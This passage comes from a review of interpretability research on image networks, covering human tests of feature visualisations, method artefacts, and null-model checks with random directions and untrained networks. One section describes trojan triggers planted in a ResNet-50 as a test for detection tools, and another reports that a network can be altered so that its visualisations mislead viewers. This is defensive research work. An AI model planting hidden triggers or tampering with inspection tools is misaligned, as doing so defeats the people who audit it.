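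The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. By the formula, people gave informed answers on 66% of trials for ResNet-50, but they could have done so on 20% of trials without seeing anything that excites the unit. The strongest images therefore added 46 percentage points for ResNet-50, compared with 53 for ViT-B/32. By this measure, ViT-B/32 is slightly easier to read, even though its original score was lower.

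The older scores are still valid measurements. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the main comparison of photographs and feature visualisations online before their occlusion experiment and got the same result, and the study of nine networks confirmed it again. But the control changes how the scores should be interpreted. Part of a good score reflects knowledge of what a unit doesn't respond to, and the size of that part differs between networks. This is knowledge about the unit, but much less than calling it a dog detector implies. The correction for ResNet-50 can't simply be applied to InceptionV1, because the two baselines that Colin and colleagues measured are quite different.

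In their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped the two-choice task and tested directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine top photographs and heat maps of where the direction was active in them. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The study scored the clicks on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the most active spot.

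The study covered six vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. Median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, to 86 for a network of about the same size that learned from labelled photographs. People did well even though the new photographs were not chosen for being extreme, which makes this the most encouraging human result so far. But the study tested directions rather than neurons, and its heat maps gave people help that earlier participants didn't have. The chance score of 50 also corresponds to a spot of average activation, so someone who always clicked on the main object might score higher without understanding anything. The four networks with the broadest training all scored below the network of their size that learned from labelled photographs, which agrees with the finding that scale doesn't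 help by itself.

### Programs in place of participants

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 alone would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore had a program take the two-choice test. The program uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. For each test photograph it computes Δ, the average similarity to the unit's strongest examples minus the average similarity to its weakest ones. The probability of a correct choice is then

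σ( α(Δ₊ − Δ₋) )

where Δ₊ belongs to the strongly activating test photograph, Δ₋ belongs to the weakly activating one, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how decisive the program is. The researchers fitted α to the human scores of 5% of the units. A unit's final score is the average over 20 such tests.

Across units, the correlation between the program's scores and people's was 0.80. Human scores from 30 responses are noisy enough that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. In InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, 236 people also took the test on previously untested units, the 42 that the program predicted would be easiest and the 42 that it predicted would be hardest. Their scores were close to the predictions, which averaged 99% for the easy units and 63% and 59% for the hard ones in the two networks.

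This is the best available evidence on how common misleading units are. The program gives a unit less than 50% when its strongest photographs look more like its weakest examples than its strongest ones, so a search for the lowest scores should find units whose photographs mislead people. In InceptionV1, the worst 42 of about 7,000 units still averaged well over 50%. So when people fail on a unit's photographs in the standard task, it seems to be mostly because the photographs give them too little information. This conclusion applies only to photographs from the extremes, not to feature visualisations or the ordinary photographs on which scores fall steeply.

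DreamSim predicts human scores almost as well as the noise allows, even though its only information about the unit is which images excite it. People may therefore be doing little more in this task than matching images that look alike. This helps them predict the unit's response to another extreme photograph, but it doesn't require an idea of what the unit detects.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel used the program to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less readable units. This finding extends the result from nine networks and is somewhat more pessimistic.

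Other automated measures assess a unit's examples or a description of the unit, not how often people misread its pictures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and checks the result against user studies. Language models have no images to compare, so the usual method scores a description in words. One language model describes what a feature responds to, and the score depends on how well a model can predict the feature's activations from that description (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026). A low score may therefore come from a clumsy description and not from the feature itself (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*). Shortcuts in the public evaluation data can also inflate scores (*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, 2026).

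### Finding a planted fault

The experiments described so far check people's answers against activations in the network. A stricter test is whether pictures help people discover something important about a network that they don't already know. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created such a test by planting 12 faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a wrong label when a certain trigger is present. For one trojan, they relabelled training photographs that happened to contain a fork as cicadas, and the network learned to label photographs with forks as cicadas. Four triggers were ordinary objects like the fork, four were small patches such as a smiley face, and four were styles, such as a jellybean texture across the whole image.

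The researchers then used nine methods to make images of what drives the network towards each wrong label, and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. One hundred people judged each method's images, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together. People picked the right trigger 49% of the time with the best single method, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Assuming that everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from recognising it. This is (p − 1/8)/(7/8), where p is the share of correct answers.

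The pictures of hidden neurons were among the least useful. For each fault, Casper and colleagues made feature visualisations of the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most raised the wrong label's score. These helped less than visualisations of the output neuron for that label. They suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that pictures of single neurons mostly show things that have little to do with the fault. Feature visualisations of the kind used in *Feature Visualization* gave no convincing sign of success even for the output neuron, but a variant in which a small network draws the image was among the best methods. No method worked in general for the style triggers. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did worse than people on the same questions, so a program that can replace people in one task can't necessarily replace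 them in another.

People can fail to find a fork without misreading a neuron. A picture may correctly show what a neuron responds to but be irrelevant to the fault, and a wrong choice among eight options may be a guess. The test is relevant to the broader belief that looking at a network's neurons one by one will reveal how the network behaves. The test is also easier than real debugging in one respect, because networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly.

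Performance on this test has since improved. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry beat the 49% record, and that two of five entries correctly named all four of a further set of secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. An entry based on feature visualisation of the output neuron named three of them but misidentified the potted plant as a Christmas tree. However, both entries that named all four compared the faulty network with a clean copy, which someone who suspects a fault in a real network may not have. One of the two also used words instead of pictures. Style triggers remained hard to find.

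The same benchmark covers tools that explain a single decision, usually by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to it. Casper and colleagues gave 16 of these tools images in which a trigger patch was plainly visible. Most struggled to highlight the patch better than a simple program that marks edges.

### How sure people are

A person who misreads a picture is likely to check it if they feel unsure. Most studies of misplaced confidence concern explanations of a model's predictions, not pictures of neurons. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using two popular explanation tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Borowski and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes two related studies. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) had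 people estimate ages from photographs of faces with a model's help, and found that faulty explanations did not lower their trust in the model. Hase and Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was did not predict how well they performed with it. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, found that scores computed without people did not capture which explanations of single decisions were useful to people. It is therefore safer to test people's answers than to rely on their feelings or on such scores.

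These results don't automatically apply to neurons, where the evidence is more mixed. In the study of nine networks, people who saw photographs at the sides were right more often when they felt sure. With feature visualisations, this held for two networks at most, so someone looking at one has little way of knowing whether they have read it correctly. But people were less confident with feature visualisations than with photographs, so they did not simply trust attractive pictures. When Borowski and colleagues asked people how intuitive the feature visualisations were, the answers varied very widely and averaged neutral.

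Some newer evaluations measure only how clear the pictures seem. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models scored sets of synthetic images for 100 sparse-autoencoder directions from 1 to 4, and gave a new method higher scores than MACO, an earlier one. The raters never had to predict an activation, so their scores can't show whether a theme that looked clear was what activated the direction.

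Colin and colleagues measured both confidence and accuracy. After studying a direction's pictures, participants described it in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was nearly the same for all six networks, between 3.38 and 3.68, although the quality of the descriptions and clicks varied considerably. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, which other researchers had treated as an example of interpretable features. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, the least agreement between people's descriptions, and the second-worst match between descriptions and images. People felt no less sure where they were more often wrong, but six networks with such small differences in confidence are too little evidence that worse pictures make people surer.

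## How much of the picture comes from the method

People predict a unit's responses less well from feature visualisations than from photographs. One likely reason is that some of the patterns in a feature visualisation come from the rules of the search rather than from the unit. In the four-pixel example, the rules only changed the picture's contrast. In a deep network, however, a search without such rules rarely produces anything recognisable, so the researcher has to add structure. Viewers can't tell which parts of the picture come from the researcher.

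### Why an unrestrained search ends in noise

According to *Feature Visualization*, a long search without regularisers brings out some of what the unit detects, but fine-grained noise still dominates the picture.

The noise has so much fine detail partly because of how image networks are built. Many layers apply their filters only at every second position. If a filter is three pixels wide, every second pixel in a row falls under two placements of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under one. The gradient sums the contributions of all placements, so it tends to be larger for the pixels covered twice, and each step of the search adds a faint checkerboard. Pooling layers, which shrink a grid of activations by, for example, keeping only the largest in each small block, have a similar effect.

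The noise also resembles the changes made in adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong label. The network responds to such patterns, so a noisy picture accurately shows what excites the unit. It is a poor guide to what excites the unit in photographs, which rarely contain these patterns.

Regularisers reduce the noise, but the search still goes beyond ordinary activations. The feature visualisations that Borowski and colleagues used activated their units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. When they stopped the search early, at the activations that photographs produce, the images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, and recognisable shapes appeared only at higher activations.

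### What each remedy adds

The simplest remedy is smoothing, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image slightly at each step. Consider a neuron with a weight of 1.5 for the left of two pixels and −0.5 for the right one. As before, pixel values are differences from average grey. The search maximises

1.5x − 0.5y − ½(x² + y²) − (μ/2)(x − y)²

where x is the left pixel, y is the right one, and μ sets the strength of the smoothing.

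| Smoothing μ | Left pixel | Right pixel | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Without smoothing, the picture is an edge with its bright side on the left. With smoothing at μ = 2, it is two fairly bright pixels. A viewer would probably conclude that the neuron detects brightness, although its weights haven't changed. The same happens on a larger scale in real networks, where smoothing suppresses genuine edges along with the noise. Filters that blur less across strong edges help a little.

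If the image is randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled by small amounts before each step, only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Broad shapes survive, but stripes one pixel wide turn into their own negative when shifted by one pixel, so their gains and losses at different positions tend to cancel. If a unit depends on exact position or very fine texture, that dependence will tend not to show in the picture.

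The search can also adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that form large areas of light and dark to fine ones that form small details. *Feature Visualization* rescales these waves to equal energy before adjusting them, so fine detail builds up more slowly. This doesn't move the peaks of the activation, but it can change which peak the search reaches. It was unclear whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. The activation was still rising after very many steps, which suggests that the search had not finished, but the rescaling reduced the noise even with every other regulariser off.

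The strongest remedy is a learned image generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. The search varies those numbers, so it can only find images that the generator can produce. These pictures look the most like photographs, but the realism may come from the generator rather than the network under study. For example, if a unit responds to fur texture but the generator always draws fur on an animal, the picture might show a dog, and a viewer would think the unit detects dogs.

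*Feature Visualization* places the remedies on a scale from no regularisation to real photographs. Pictures nearer the realistic end include more things that merely appear alongside whatever excites the unit. Making a picture more realistic therefore reduces its advantage over a photograph, which was meant to be that it separates what excites the unit from what merely appears with it.

Researchers still rely on the early remedies. *SALVE* (2025) combines smoothing, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that a plain search still often produces noise like that in adversarial examples. It uses the 2017 method with the default transformations from a software library.

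### The same unit under different settings

Researchers who make a feature visualisation face several choices that have little to do with the unit, such as when to stop the search. Geirhos and colleagues note that there is no principled way to decide this, and for one figure they chose the stopping points that looked best, which ranged from 6 to 512 steps. They also found that turning off the usual random transformations gave substantially different pictures.

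For an output unit, the researcher can maximise either the raw score of a class or its probability. Maximising the probability often produces an image that makes the other classes unlikely, instead of one that shows the intended class. The researcher can also make several pictures at once and push them to differ from one another. This can reveal the range of things a unit responds to, but according to *Feature Visualization* it can also add unrelated details, such as eyes. Someone who sees eyes in one picture out of four can't tell whether they come from the unit or from the push to make the pictures differ.

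*Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares such choices more systematically. Its search starts from a photograph instead of noise and raises a unit's activation, while a penalty limits how far the activations in some chosen layer may drift from those of the original photograph. Changing one setting at a time, with the network held fixed, had these effects:

| Setting | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|
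| Very weak penalty | Large changes across the whole image |
| Very strong penalty | No visible change to the photograph |
| Penalty on pixels instead of a layer | Faint patterns everywhere, including the background |
| Penalty on an early layer | Changes mostly where the photograph already contains relevant details |
| Penalty on a deep layer | Distortions and new shapes across the image |
| Only small crops of the image at each step | Many tiny hallucinated objects |
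| Pixels instead of waves | Noise like that in adversarial examples |

The recommended settings are those that gave natural-looking results. Choosing settings this way is reasonable for making pictures people can interpret, but it also favours pictures that look meaningful, whether or not the meaning comes from the unit.

### Following a picture through the network

A picture that depends heavily on its settings can still be a good guide if the network processes it much as it processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues designed a check for this and ran it on an unaltered InceptionV1. If a visualisation of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should produce roughly the same activations throughout the layers as photographs of cats do.

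They took ten random classes, made ten visualisations of each class's output unit, and recorded every layer's activations for the visualisations and for photographs that the network classified correctly. For each layer they calculated the average rank correlation between two sets of activations, which is high when the same activations are large in both. The result on their scale is

s = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

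where ρ_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, ρ_same compares two photographs of the same class, and ρ_diff compares photographs of different classes. Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.4 in some layer, a cat and a pizza have 0.1, and a cat visualisation and a cat photograph have 0.13. Then s is 0.1. A value of 1 means that the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other. At 0, it is no more similar to them than a photograph of something else.

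The similarity values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Through most of the network, a cat visualisation was no more similar to a cat photograph than a photograph of an airplane or a pizza was. The rise near the end is not very reassuring, because the search is designed to activate the final unit, and that activation has to come from the layers just before it.

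Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how an unaltered network processes natural images. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations depict unrelated things while its accuracy barely changes, from 69.1% to 68.7% in one case. The first result is more worrying because it involves no deception.

### How far the result reaches

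Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would do as badly as visualisations, which look nothing like photographs. They used two other sets of photographs, one collected separately for the same classes and one containing only objects outside the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same kind in these sets were still much more similar to each other than visualisations were to the original photographs. An ordinary change of subject or source therefore doesn't explain the result.

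Another reply is that differences in the early layers don't matter, because those layers respond to edges, colours and textures, and a picture of a cat can be useful without having a photograph's edges. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level differences would be harmless. The result is also hard to interpret in very early layers, because two cats may have little more in common there than a cat and a pizza, which makes s a ratio of two small numbers. But neither point explains the low values in the middle of the network, where *Feature Visualization* itself describes units that respond to parts of objects.

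The measure may exaggerate the difference because it compares activations position by position, while a visualisation often repeats fragments of an object all over the image. A visualisation could therefore activate the same channels as a photograph but in different places. Photographs of cats also show the cat in different places, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. Comparing each channel's average activation across the image would help settle this.

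The experiment's narrow scope is a more serious limitation. It covers only last-layer units, for ten classes of one network. The researchers chose the last layer because each unit there has a known meaning, but most units that interpretability researchers try to explain are hidden. A picture of a hidden channel passes through fewer layers before it reaches its target, and it might follow the usual route more or less closely. The result is good evidence that the standard method can produce a convincing picture by an unusual route, but it doesn't establish how often this happens for hidden units.

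Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture is right either. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A picture of realistic cows on grass would pass, but a viewer would mistake the unit for a cow detector.

### MACO

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the 2017 method for newer networks, where it often fails even with many random transformations. They found that the pictures it produced for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, builds each picture from waves. It fixes each wave's strength at its average in ImageNet photographs, so the search can change only the wave's phase, which is where its peaks and troughs lie. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so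 the search can still produce shapes while the overall balance of broad and fine detail stays natural.

The most realistic pictures produced activations well below the highest ones. The full MACO method raised the class scores of one vision transformer to 5.1 on average. Without its random crops and added noise, the scores reached 11.7, but the pictures looked less like photographs. Removing the transformations from the 2017 method raised its scores from 3.2 to 12.4.

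The human study used the task of choosing between two partly covered copies of a photograph. Each participant had 57 trials on output units from three networks, and the analysis included 174 of the 191 people recruited. With MACO pictures, the odds of a correct choice were 2.5 times as high as with no pictures, or twice as high when a mask faded out the less important areas. With the 2017 method, they were about 1.3 times as high, which was not a significant improvement. MACO pictures also did better than the 2017 pictures in a direct comparison.

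MACO pictures clearly helped people here, but every unit stood for a class such as "broccoli" or "hot dog". A person who recognises broccoli in the picture can choose the copy where the broccoli is visible without learning anything more about the network. Fel and colleagues also left out of the analysis 17 people who scored significantly below chance. These people may have misunderstood the task, but the group would also include anyone the pictures systematically misled. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic pictures don't necessarily explain a network, and that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal a flaw in what the network has learned. They don't report running the layer-by-layer check.

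### Networks that resist small changes

One can also change the network instead of the search. Adversarial training shows a network images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes, until such changes have little effect on its answers. A search on such a network produces less noise because fine patterns affect its activations less. A unit whose output changes slowly is also easier to predict from its extremes, according to the impossibility theorems.

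These networks narrow the gap between visualisations and photographs but don't close it. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues found that the activations from visualisations and photographs were closer together, and some units responded slightly more to certain photographs than to their own visualisations. However, a small classifier that had learned to tell InceptionV1's visualisations from photographs also did so for this network, with 99.2% accuracy. They ran the layer-by-layer check only on InceptionV1, so it is unknown whether the robust network processes its visualisations more like photographs. Even if it does, the visualisations describe that network, and an ordinarily trained one has different weights.

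### Pictures that borrow from photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a noise image until each channel's activations have the same distribution as in 50 reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. The photographs either come from a class or are crops that strongly excite a hidden neuron. Suppose a channel has values of 5, 2 and 3 at three positions in the picture, and 4, 0 and 1 in the photographs. The search matches these values in order of size, so it pushes 5 towards 4, 3 towards 1 and 2 towards 0. This discourages repeated features, such as dozens of eyes, because photographs rarely contain them.

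In their comparison, VITAL did better than the older methods. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures, 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the 2017 method. Another test compared pictures of 90 hidden neurons with the 50 photographs that most excited each neuron. MACO's pictures excited the neuron more than the photograph did in 26% of comparisons, against 31% for the 2017 method and 56% for VITAL. A heavily regularised picture can therefore fail to excite a neuron more than ordinary photographs do. One possible reason is that MACO's search scores random crops, while the comparison uses the whole picture.

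The results here also depend on the settings. In their own tests, Fel and colleagues found that six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the pictures MACO made for a different ResNet. Görgün and colleagues also tried larger MACO pictures, which they found easier to read, but ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to only 2% of them.

VITAL's pictures depend heavily on the reference photographs. When the researchers mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the set, ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class, but the share that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%. With reference photographs chosen entirely at random, the pictures became incoherent.

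In a test with partly covered photographs, 42 people were right about hidden neurons 95% of the time with VITAL and 89% with MACO. The results include no group without pictures, and in a pilot for the MACO study, people without pictures scored 83% on a similar task. Görgün and colleagues don't report the layer-by-layer check either. Passing it would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for other methods, because VITAL's search already optimizes for matching the activations of photographs in several layers.

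Of the papers proposing these repairs, only *Feature Accentuation* reports passing the test. On InceptionV1, using photographs from 50 classes, its pictures were on average even more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. Conventional visualisations failed again. But each search began from a photograph that the network had already classified correctly, and such photographs score 1 on average before any change. A search from the same photographs without the penalty drifted away from the natural route, so the pass does show that the method can strengthen a class without leaving that route. It doesn't show that the added details were already in the photograph. When the researchers raised the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph, school-bus features appeared on it, although the iguana strongly suppressed that score. They therefore recommend a mask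 that hides changes in places that didn't originally contribute to the activation.

These pictures helped people only a little. The test used 50 hidden units, about 300 people, and photographs chosen because they excited a unit for unusual reasons. People chose correctly 58.4% of the time with the altered photographs, 55.9% with a top example and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper describes the advantage as significant, but it gives standard errors of about 5 points each, twice the gap between the two kinds of picture.

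*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the search to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. For one sparse-autoencoder direction, the top examples had no visible theme, but the search produced diagonal compositions from every random start. The direction may really represent diagonal composition, even though the examples didn't show it. But agreement between random starts can't rule out a contribution from the method, because every start goes through the same search. The layer-by-layer check doesn't directly apply, since it needs a class of images that the direction is known to represent. A more direct test would compare how strongly ordinary images with and without strong diagonals activate the direction.

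## Whether random directions and untrained networks look meaningful too

To check whether pictures of neurons support a claim, a researcher can apply the same method to a null model, a case where there is nothing of the claimed kind to find, and see whether the pictures look different. Suppose the claim is that training has given each neuron in a layer its own job, and the evidence is that 80% of the neurons have top examples with an obvious common theme. If 80% of arbitrary mixtures of those neurons also have a theme, the result is not evidence for the claim, because themes would be just as common without separate jobs.

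The right null model depends on the claim. Researchers compare single neurons with random mixtures of neurons in the same trained network to test whether single neurons are the right units to study. To test whether the network learned a theme, they compare it with an untrained network.

### Mixing two neurons

A layer of n neurons turns each input into n activations, which are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction in this space is a list of weights v₁, …, vₙ whose squares add up to 1. An input's activation along the direction is

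v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ

where a₁, …, aₙ are the activations of the neurons. A single neuron is the direction with a weight of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. Any direction can therefore have top examples and feature visualisations, just as a neuron can.

Suppose neuron P responds to dogs and neuron Q to cars. Rotating both axes by about 53 degrees gives the directions v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (−0.8, 0.6).

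| Photograph | P | Q | Along v | Along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| Car in a street | 0 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Dog in a car | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest photograph for v shows a dog and a car together, so v looks like the mixture it is. But in a large set of photographs, the top examples for w would all show cars without dogs, and a viewer might call w a car detector even though it is just as arbitrary as v. The turn also loses no information, because P's activation is 0.6 times the activation along v minus 0.8 times the activation along w, and a similar sum gives Q's.

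### Top examples judged by eye

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in the space of activations, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet. For each neuron or direction, they picked the images with the highest activations from a set that the networks had not seen in training. The images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a neuron. For example, one neuron's digits shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's digits shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual neurons.

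The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Szegedy and colleagues show a few rows of images and judge them by eye, without counting how many neurons and directions gave images with a shared theme. Shared themes are also too easy to find in handwritten digits. Ten images of the digit 2 have many strokes in common whichever direction is used to select them, and one of the themes is as loose as "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke".

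### Counting concepts after a rotation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer's eye with a count. They combined several image collections with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, a program marks the area M where the activation is in the unit's top 0.5%, and compares it with the area L that a concept covers:

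IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This is the area that M and L share, divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If a unit's marked area is 1,000 pixels and dogs cover 2,000, an overlap of 116 pixels is enough, so almost 90% of the marked area can lie outside the dogs.

Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and counted how many different concepts had a detector. When they rotated all 256 axes at random, the number fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the rotated layer is as useful for classification as the original, and a loss of information can't explain the drop. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*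 (2017), reports a significant drop for two networks.

The neurons' own axes may be special because ReLU cuts off each neuron's output at zero separately, which gives training a way to isolate a concept on one neuron. There is no such cut-off along a mixture of neurons. But the axes may be less special in other networks. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

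### Why the two tests disagree

Both results can be right, because a viewer can notice any theme, while the program detects only concepts on its list of labels. If the top examples of a random direction all had a diagonal composition, a viewer would see a theme, but the program would probably find nothing. The list leaves out some themes that people see. Among the fifth-layer units that people could interpret, raters accepted the program's label for 71% and a human label for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

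The number of images may also matter. Szegedy and colleagues looked at about ten images per direction, whereas the top 0.5% of positions in 10,000 images with 169 positions each is 8,450 positions. A random direction's few highest activations may come mostly from one neuron that has a large weight and responds extremely strongly to one kind of image. At lower activations, many neurons contribute, and the images may no longer share a theme. If this conjecture is right, a direction could look coherent in ten images and still fail the count.

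The 80% drop is in the number of distinct concepts matched. If 30 of the rotated axes all matched "sky", they would add only one to the total. The share of axes that match some concept may therefore have fallen by less than 80%.

*Feature Visualization* reports from experience that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which is consistent with both studies. Its examples of random directions can't show how often, because the researchers picked interpretable ones by hand. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares random directions in a language model with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In one comparison of 162 of each, the features scored 46% for interpretability and the random directions scored 20%.

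The count by Bau and colleagues is the better evidence, because it applies one standard to the same layer before and after rotation. In that AlexNet, neurons are better places to look for meaning than random directions. But a shared theme in a neuron's few top examples is only weak evidence that the neuron is special, because the top examples for random directions often share a theme too.

### Face neurons without training

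A neuron can be selective even if its weights are random. Neuron A in the four-pixel example detected an edge because its weights were positive on the left and negative on the right. If a coin toss decides the sign of each weight, one neuron in 16 has this pattern, or about 16 in a layer of 256. Each one gives a higher total for an edge that is bright on the left than for one that is bright on the right, and a picture of it would correctly show an edge that is bright on the left.

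Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found something similar on a larger scale. They gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the 43,264 neurons in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces, while chance alone should produce only about 20 at the threshold they used. These neurons also responded more to faces in several new sets of images, and they responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects.

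Baek and colleagues then made pictures of what these neurons respond to most strongly, and the pictures looked like faces. One of their two methods used an image generator trained on photographs, so some of the likeness may have come from the generator. The other method, which built each picture from random light and dark blobs, also produced face-like patterns. Some neurons responded most strongly to other things, such as flowers. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* extends the search to nine categories, including monitors, beds and chairs.

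The network had not been trained on any faces, but someone who saw such a picture would naturally think it had learned to detect them. However, responding more strongly to faces than to five other categories of tidy images is much easier than marking where an object is in a cluttered scene. By the stricter standard of Bau and colleagues, detectors for objects and parts began to appear in AlexNet only after about 10,000 training steps.

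### Randomising a trained network

The best-known test with random weights concerns saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a single decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back, and checked whether the maps changed. Maps of the plain gradient changed, but maps from Guided Backprop, a popular method that discards negative gradients and produces cleaner-looking maps, hardly did. The Guided Backprop maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

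In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) reply that the choice of images may explain the similarity. If an image contains only a single digit, a map for a random network may highlight the digit, as a map for the trained network should. They therefore paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. Guided Backprop then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. The objection is fair, and it also applies to pictures of neurons. A trained network can resemble its null model because the images leave little room for a difference.

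### Features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, the second networks that split a layer's activations into features. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. They compared five versions of each model:

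| Version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Trained model | Everything |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | What the model learned about each token by itself |
| Random weights and embeddings | The design of the model and the typical size of its weights |
| The model before its first training step | The design of the model |
| Trained model with fresh noise in place of each embedding | Learned weights, but no stable link between a token and its activations |

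They scored the features in the usual way, by how well a language model could predict activations from a description in words. In the larger models, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. The version with fresh noise scored close to chance, so scores on this test do drop when there is nothing to describe. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

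The descriptions may have fitted equally well, but they described different kinds of feature. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it stayed low, because most features responded to one token or a few. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe and gets a high score, but it says little about what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. Their point is that the average score doesn't reveal it.

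Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They fixed its directions at random values, fixed the patterns that switch its features on, or let each direction move only slightly from a random start. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They were about as good for making targeted changes to the model's output, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72.

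The autoencoders whose directions could move a little are not entirely random, though. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with some learned concept, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So a good score from such an autoencoder is weaker evidence against the metric than a good score from one with fixed directions.

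### The dead salmon

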